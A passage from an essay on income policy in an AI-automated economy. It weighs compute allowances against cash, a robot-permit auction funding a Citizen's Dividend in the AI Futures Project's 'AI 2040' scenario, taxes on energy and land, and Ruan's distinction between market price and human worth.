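A fixed percentage of all compute would be safer. If total compute grows tenfold while the price falls to 50 cents an hour, the person's share grows from 10 hours to 100 and sells for $50. In an economy like Restrepo's, where nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, dividing half the compute equally among people would give them almost half of all income. They would get much less in an economy like Barnett's, where land is scarce and its rent rises.

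People who need to sell their compute may also get a low price, because a hungry person cannot wait for a better offer and unsold hours of compute cannot be saved for later. Suppose a person has 10 hours to sell and could earn 10 cents an hour by using the compute themselves. The only buyer would pay up to $2 an hour. If the person gets 30% of the $1.90 gain from the sale, the price is 67 cents an hour, and the 10 hours bring in $6.70, which is not enough for food. If many buyers competed, the price would be close to $2, so a well-run compute market would help even though compute works poorly as money.

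The problem would be worse if the slice were only credit for one company's model. Mining companies used to pay some workers in tokens they could spend only at the company's shop. An AI company that issued credits could similarly raise its prices or change the rules on resale.

A government could avoid most of these problems by selling the compute itself and paying people in cash. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that assesses 24 policies, favours a negative income tax, which pays cash to people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. This is weak support for cash over compute, because the paper relies on an automated evaluation by AI agents. A better reason to prefer cash is that people can spend it directly on food or compute, without first having to find a buyer for compute they were given.

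Compute could give people more control than cash if they owned the machines. Epoch AI describes an extreme version in which each citizen owns valuable equipment with a kill switch, so a government that seized the machines might be left with scrap. The switch would protect its owner only if nobody could remove it or force the owner to hand over the controls. A monthly allowance of computing time would not provide this protection.

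Some proposals treat compute as a public resource for people who already have a use for it. OpenAI (2024) suggested that states could ask for a share of new compute in return for subsidising AI infrastructure. The AI Action Plan calls for giving researchers better access to private companies' computing resources. Girishankar (2026), in *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, includes community access to compute in a wider plan to help Americans train, start businesses and build wealth. Such access could be very valuable to a scientist or someone starting a company, but most people could not live on it.

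### Permits and the Citizen's Dividend

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that forecasts AI, presents the most ambitious plan to share income from compute in its scenario *AI 2040* (2026). In the scenario, which the group calls Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this agreement but does not predict that it will happen. The effects described in the scenario are what the group predicts would follow from the agreement.

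Under Plan A, countries limit how many robots and how much compute companies can build. Companies bid for permits and can resell them. The US government pays most of its permit revenue to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend.

Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and would earn its owner $100,000 over its lifetime, after subtracting running costs and discounting future earnings to their value today. Without a limit, companies would keep building robots until competition brought those earnings down to about $20,000. If the government sells permits for only 1 million robots, companies will pay up to $80,000 for each permit. The auction could then raise up to $80 billion, or about $300 for each American adult.

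The dividend could fall when the government allows more robots. If it sold 3 million permits and each robot then earned only $40,000, companies would pay up to $20,000 per permit, and the auction would raise $60 billion. People might still be better off, because more robots would make more goods at lower prices. A government that wanted to maximise the dividend could therefore limit robots more than safety required, which would keep goods scarcer.

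Plan A's predicted dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. The first payment would cost about $12 trillion, more than a third of today's US output, and the 2035 payment would cost more than eight times today's output. Payments this large depend on very rapid growth, and the AI Futures Project's model has the world economy growing about 200-fold during the 2030s. An auction can share out the income from robots and compute, but it cannot ensure that the income will be large enough to fund these payments.

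Growiec and colleagues regard the scheme as similar to a capital tax that funds a UBI, with the same drawback that a small group still owns the machines. Its main advantage is that companies must pay before they build, so the payment is harder to avoid than a tax on profits, particularly if governments monitor the zones where the machines operate. But paying in advance could favour the largest companies, which can raise the money most easily.

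In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Almost everyone would depend on a payment that the government could reduce. Americans could vote against politicians who reduced it, but people abroad could not. Benzinga reports that the United States would send about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. By then, Americans would receive 100 times as much.

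### Taxes on energy and land

Governments could also tax the resources that machines use, without limiting how many machines companies build. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) estimates that taxes on labour provide two thirds of US federal revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible replacements, including taxes on AI chips and on data centres' electricity, water and emissions.

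Electricity is easy to tax because meters already measure it. But a company can build its next data centre in a country with a lower tax. It can also use more efficient chips, which is good for the environment but reduces tax revenue. If a data centre does the same work with half the electricity, it pays half the tax.

A small energy tax would raise very little compared with the cost of a basic income. Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes a charge of $2 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh). One of the largest AI campuses would pay $18–20 million a year, which is about 4% of its electricity bill and hundredths of a percent of the value of the compute it sells. A hundred such campuses would pay about $2 billion a year, or $6 for each American. To give every American $15,000 a year, the charge on those campuses would have to exceed $5,000 per megawatt-hour, roughly 100 times what they now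 pay for electricity, and most of them would close or move long before it got that high.

Land is much harder to move. Suppose a company will pay at most $100 a day to rent a plot for a data centre, and a tax takes $60 of that. The landowner cannot pass the tax on, because the company would refuse to pay $160 and there is just as much land as before. So the tax does not discourage anyone from using the land. But it lowers the plot's sale price, so a family that had put all its savings into land would lose much of them.

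Governments would also have to separate the value of the land from the value of what people have built on it. If they taxed both, owners would have less reason to build. Growiec and colleagues cite this difficulty and also point out that natural resources account for less than 5% of income. Even a tax that took all of that income in the United States would raise at most about $4,700 per person a year, less than a third of a $15,000 UBI.

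A land tax could raise much more revenue if land became the main limit on growth. In the thousandfold example based on Barnett's argument, a 50% tax on income from land would provide about $8 a person a day before the expansion and $4,175 afterwards. A land tax is therefore a poor replacement for wages today, but it could work well in that later economy, when people would need it most. If machines stayed scarcer than land, as Growiec and colleagues expect, governments would have to tax the machines or their owners instead.

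### Market price and human worth

In the first example, cheap software cut the bookkeeper's wage to $2 a day. That is what the employer would otherwise spend on software, and it doesn't measure how much the bookkeeper matters.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) distinguishes price from value. Prices reflect scarcity, property rights and market power, so a very useful digital service can cost almost nothing while a harmful monopoly charges a lot. Ruan proposes judging a policy, company or technology by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. Gains in one area cannot always make up for serious losses in another; cheaper entertainment, for example, would not compensate people for losing access to food.

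Ruan also distinguishes between losing paid tasks and losing a role that people value. A teacher whose school replaces them with software loses a wage, but may also lose daily contact with children, the respect of the children's parents and a sense of purpose. A UBI could replace the wage without replacing the rest. Conversely, someone who cares for a sick parent may have a very valuable role but no wage.

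The theory is much less useful for making decisions. Ruan describes it in words and leaves the mathematics and measurement for later. Suppose a data centre would cut the price of medical advice for a million people and put 500 people out of work. Two officials could both accept Ruan's definition and still disagree about whether to allow the data centre, because they weigh health and employment differently. Ruan says society should make such choices openly, through a legitimate procedure. That is sensible, but people who have lost their leverage might have little say in the procedure.

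Ruan's theory also assumes, rather than proves, that people matter and that policies should improve their lives. Most people would accept this without a theory. The $2 wage is no reason to reject the assumption, since it was never a measure of the bookkeeper's life, but an employer could agree with all of this and still pay $2.
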